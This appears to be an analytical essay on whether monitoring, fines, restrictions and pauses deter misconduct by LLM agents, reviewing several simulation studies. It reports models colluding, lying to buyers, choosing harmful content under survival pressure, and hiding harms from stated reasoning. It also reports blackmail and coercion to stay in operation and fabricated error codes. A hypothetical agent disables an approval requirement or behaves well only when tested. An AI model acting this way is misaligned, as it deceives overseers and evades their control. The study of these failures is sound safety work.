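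The experiment compared three sets of rules. In the first, the models simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, software checked the public market data for signs of collusion and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. A firm could return to good standing when its penalty expired or by earning credits. In every round, the models received a notice of what the software monitored, their current status, the penalties and how to regain good standing. The software did not override their production decisions.

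Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each set of rules 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various pairs. Average collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with penalties. Severe collusion fell from 45 of the 90 runs to 5. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

This experiment meets the conditions for deterrence much better than Teo's does. The notices stated the rules and each firm's status, and the software applied the penalties automatically. The models had instructions to make a profit, so a fine hindered that goal.

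It still doesn't establish that the penalties caused the effect. The notices also reminded the models every round what was being monitored and how to put things right, and a model may follow such guidance without weighing the fine. Testing a fourth set of rules, with the same notices but no fines, would separate the two explanations. Also, only the last step of the ladder took away anything other than money, so the evidence for demotion is indirect.

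*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a smaller comparison with the same weakness, studies agents that ask one another for favours that bypass the intended workflow, such as a change to shared software. When the researchers added a scoring penalty for harm and repeated feedback about that harm, some agents stopped making changes, including one safe change. Others kept helping but chose safer methods, such as narrower permissions. Choices clearly changed, but the agents received the penalty and the feedback together, so they may have been correcting their mistakes rather than avoiding the penalty.

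Sometimes a penalty limits the damage while the agent keeps misbehaving. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies reputation penalties for language models that sell goods in a simulated marketplace. Its preferred rule penalises only complaints above a low rate. The researchers told a model to lie only as much as it could without penalty, but it could not judge the amount and lied far too often, at rates between 47% and 77%, so its reputation collapsed.

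The preferred rule kept the cheating seller between 0.24 and 0.35 on the study's scale of harm. Under a rule that reacted only when complaints crossed a threshold, the seller reached 0.52 to 0.71 because it could make sales between alarms. The study calls this deterrence, but "containment" is more accurate because the seller kept lying.

### When the threat provokes misconduct

A threat can also push an agent towards misconduct. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten language models choose internet memes about news events and post them to online communities for points. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or called for violence. The prompt always warned that harmful memes might be removed, and the simulation removed 30% of them. In one version, a model also had to reach an earnings target to stay in the game.

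With the target in force, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The increase appeared from the first round, before the models had lost anything. Sakib and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the elimination rule and less to the threatening language. Choosing harmful memes was also a mistake, because they had a lower expected return in every event.

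Su's finding that a threat changed nothing is harder to generalise given this result, because here an announced consequence did change what models chose. The threat was about earnings, so it moved them towards earnings. Companies that restrict agents for poor results risk a similar shift.

Suppose the company requires approval for any renewals agent with fewer than 50 renewals at the end of day five, and a slow week has left one agent with 46. If the agent is honest, it loses 30 renewals to the restriction. If it takes the shortcut, it reaches 52 and loses 30 only if the company catches it, or 15 on average. The shortcut therefore gains the agent 6 renewals and saves it another 15 on average, so the approval requirement that usually deters the shortcut now encourages it.

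Sakib and colleagues also conclude that removing posts doesn't deter harmful choices. In a tournament among the ten models, the rate of harmful choices was 63.3% after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. But models that choose more harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they are overrepresented in the 63.3% figure. If each model had made harmful choices at its own average rate regardless of removals, the tournament results imply that the rates would have been about 50% after a removal and 45% otherwise.

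This bias accounts for only about 5 of the 29 points. The figures may not all cover the same rounds, though, since the two conditional rates imply a lower overall average than the models' individual results do. Even without these problems, the comparison would show only how models react to a penalty they have just received. Testing whether the threat of removal deters them would require running the same game without removals.

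The pressure also made misconduct harder to spot. Without the target, GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk in its stated reasoning for every harmful meme it chose. With the target, it did so for only 43% of them. If the company finds invented deadlines by reading its agents' stated reasons, a similar drop would cut its detection rate from one half to about 21%. The expected loss from the shortcut on day five would then fall from 15 renewals to 6.4, barely more than the gain, and by day six the threat would no longer deter the agent. Sakib and colleagues caution that they counted words from a fixed list, which shows whether a model's reasoning mentions a harm but not whether the model recognises it.

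Elimination from a game is closer to shutdown than to demotion. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) is more relevant because it included threats to a model's autonomy. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the market experiment, describes the study's insider-threat simulations, in which models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could take actions. It reports that the models often resorted to deception, coercion and blackmail when this seemed useful for reaching an objective or staying in operation, even while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules. Those models date from 2025, and newer models in *AM-Bench* tended to react less to a threatened restriction than to a threatened shutdown.

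Such results don't imply that every threat of restriction is dangerous, because an agent that can keep its permissions by behaving well gains nothing by interfering with the harness. But if it learns on the evening of day five that it will need approval starting the next morning whatever it does, it could save 30 renewals by disabling the requirement. An agent that the company has just caught is in the same position. The company should therefore apply a restriction before announcing it, and leave the agent a way to earn its permissions back.

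Su recognises that a capable agent with a valuable future in its job may protect that future by means other than good behaviour. One safeguard Su proposes is to make it easy for the principal to reset the agent's memory and record. But a reset also removes the long-term stake that made the threat effective, so the principal gains control over the agent but loses the deterrent.

Restrictions can cause misconduct even in an agent that isn't trying to protect anything. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, examines agents whose rules leave them no honest answer. For example, an agent may have to stay in character, lack access to the data a customer asks about, and be forbidden to refer the customer elsewhere. These agents made things up, including error codes, and didn't stop once they had started. A company that cuts off a renewals agent's access to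 the contract system should therefore also let it tell customers that it can't help at the moment.

Access to a person who can approve things may help for the same reason. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, favours that bypassed the workflow fell from 54% to zero when a reviewer was available throughout. The agents that had been asking for favours also completed 93% of their tasks, up from 54%. Closer supervision gave these agents a legitimate way to finish their work, so they had less need to bypass the workflow.

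### After a pause

Suppose a developer pauses a model that got around its limits during a long task. The developer trains the model further, restores it with fewer tools and closer monitoring, and sees no more incidents. The pause contained the model, and the missing tools still restrict what it can do. The training may also have changed the model. Deterrence can have contributed only if the restored model has information about why it lost access and predicts that it would lose access again after another offence.

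To separate the effects of deterrence, training and selection from containment, the developer could give copies of the model all their tools back in an isolated test environment. It would test the original version with and without a notice about the pause and the penalty for a further offence. Fewer offences with the notice would point to deterrence, especially if a reminder of the rules that mentioned no penalty had less effect. Comparing the original version with the retrained one, both without the notice, would measure the effect of training. If the developer had chosen the restored version from several candidates because of its clean record, it could measure the effect of selection by comparing that version with a candidate picked at random.

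The tests would have to be large. If the original version offends in 10% of runs and the notice halves that rate, the developer needs about 430 runs with the notice and 430 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Su's experiment had 60 runs in each group.

Even a large test can be misleading, because models can behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, as Pierucci and colleagues note. A retrained model might avoid the shortcut because it expects the test results to determine its permissions. The developer would then credit the training with an improvement that lasts only while the model believes someone is checking.
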